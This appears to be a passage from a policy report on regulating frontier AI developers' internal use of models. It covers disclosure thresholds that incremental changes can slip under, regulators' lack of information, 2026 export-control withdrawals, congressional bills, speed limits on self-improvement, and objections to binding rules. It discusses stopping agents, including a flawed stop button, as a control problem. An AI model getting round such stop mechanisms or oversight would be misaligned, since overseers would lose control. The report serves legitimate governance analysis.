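Frequent small changes can go undisclosed even where a law clearly applies. Both state laws let the developer decide how much a model must change before disclosure is required. Suppose a company sets the limit at a 5% improvement on some test, and its engineers make 40 changes in two months, each improving the score by 2%. No single change reaches the limit, but 1.02^40 is about 2.2, so the score more than doubles without any disclosure. The quarterly summary may eventually reveal this. The EU's code requires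 an update when a model's abilities have changed materially, for instance because it has new tools, but the developer again judges what is material.

The lack of information is harder to fix because a regulator usually needs to know that a system exists, and roughly what it can do, before it can show that the law covers it and demand details. Regulators can learn about products on sale from customers, journalists and competitors, but there may be no evidence of an internal agent outside the company. New York's register lists companies but not their systems. Both states receive summaries rather than the underlying test results, and have no independent way to check the summaries. In Europe, developers must provide detailed reports on a model's abilities when they place it on the market. For a purely internal model, the Commission mainly gets a high-level description of the company's procedures.

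Lawmakers could base the duty on what a system does, such as work the company relies on or access to sensitive infrastructure. That is the right target, but regulators would have to trust the developer's description. Lawmakers could instead base the duty on how much computing a system uses in operation, which is easier to verify but only loosely related to danger. An inspector could use both measures, first checking computing records to find the large internal systems and then asking what each one does.

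Kwon and Casper also mention barring a developer from releasing products until it can show that its internal use complies. This sanction is attractive because governments already control access to their markets. It wouldn't deter a developer that no longer cared about sales, but few companies can pay for large training runs without customers.

### Washington in 2026

In June 2026, the federal government showed that it could get a model withdrawn without any AI statute. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an executive order that month called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government would see top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced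 models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice.

A developer that has watched a rival lose its best models for 19 days will probably treat a "voluntary" request as an order. That gives the government considerable influence over releases, but taking a model away from customers doesn't stop its developer from using it. Export law exists to protect national security and foreign policy, not to check whether someone can stop an agent at any hour. Developers also can't easily prepare for a test without knowing its details. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that officials were still withholding details in early November.

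Three major proposals from members of Congress would provide a proper legal basis, but none was law in early December. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in place.

The bills differ in how much control they would impose during development. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so it is the least definite about what developers must do. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, which is a strong rule but comes too late to prevent harm during internal use. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would regulate development most directly. It would put government evaluators inside AI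 companies and let officials require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, so a victim like Hugging Face might be able to claim damages without waiting for a regulator. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Amodei has proposed something similar from the industry's side. His outline for legislation has five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. The speed limits are the most relevant to human control because they would apply to what companies, including Anthropic, do with AI in their own laboratories.

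A limit on the speed of AI development is hard to enforce if nobody can measure the speed. Estimates of Anthropic's speed-up varied widely with the method. If the law set the limit at twice the old pace, a developer could choose a method that put its estimate below the limit. Regulators could more easily enforce a rule about the work itself, such as one that forbids AI systems from starting a large training run without a named person's approval. Such a rule wouldn't guarantee that the person understood what she was approving, but an inspector could at least check whether she had approved it.

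### Objections to binding rules

Complying with rules costs money, which can favour large developers because they can pay lawyers and auditors more easily than small ones can. Lawmakers can limit this by setting a size threshold, as California did when it reserved its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The burden also depends on what the rule requires. Stopping every copy of a model in an unannounced drill might take up a few hours of computing, whereas reading every line that its agents write would require giving up most of the agents. Kwon and Casper warn that a rule with a poorly defined scope could also burden harmless research, which is a good reason to apply the rule to systems with real access and exempt small experiments.

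The objection about speed is more serious. The Omnibus delayed Article 14 by 16 months for stand-alone systems. If the length of the tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow sixteenfold in that time. Legislators can reduce the problem by writing the required result into law, such as a maximum time for halting a system, and leaving the method to codes that officials can revise. The EU did something like this for the most advanced models, and those duties took effect on schedule. But codes are quick to revise partly because developers help write the details, and a regulator has to notice when developers have given themselves too much discretion.

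Officials may also know too little to use their powers well. A regulator that can't tell a dangerous result from a harmless one could halt a harmless run or be talked out of halting a dangerous one. Kwon and Casper accept that inspection would require secure facilities and experts, and they cite nuclear, pharmaceutical and banking supervision as evidence that governments can acquire both. Experts are harder to hire in AI, because the developers being supervised pay far better. Still, several of the most useful checks don't require rare expertise. For example, an official with a stopwatch and a complete list of running copies could have found the flaw in Mara's stop button.

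Another objection is foreign competition. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. That argument has some force against a limit on speed, since a country that slows down loses part of its lead if its rivals don't. It has much less force against a duty to be able to stop a model, because a developer that can't stop its own agents has gained little advantage over its rivals. The EU also applies its Act to foreign companies that sell there, so moving abroad helps a company only if it gives up that market or keeps its most capable models in-house, outside Europe.

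A government could use the power to halt AI development to punish a company it dislikes or to reserve the best models for the state. In this report, an "independent" authority is one that is independent of the developer, so politicians may still control it. Published criteria, hearings and court review are long-established safeguards against such abuse. Before the Commission fines a developer, it must disclose its preliminary findings and let the company respond. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A regulator may still need to order an immediate halt when a run is out of control, but the order could expire after a few days unless a judge renewed it.
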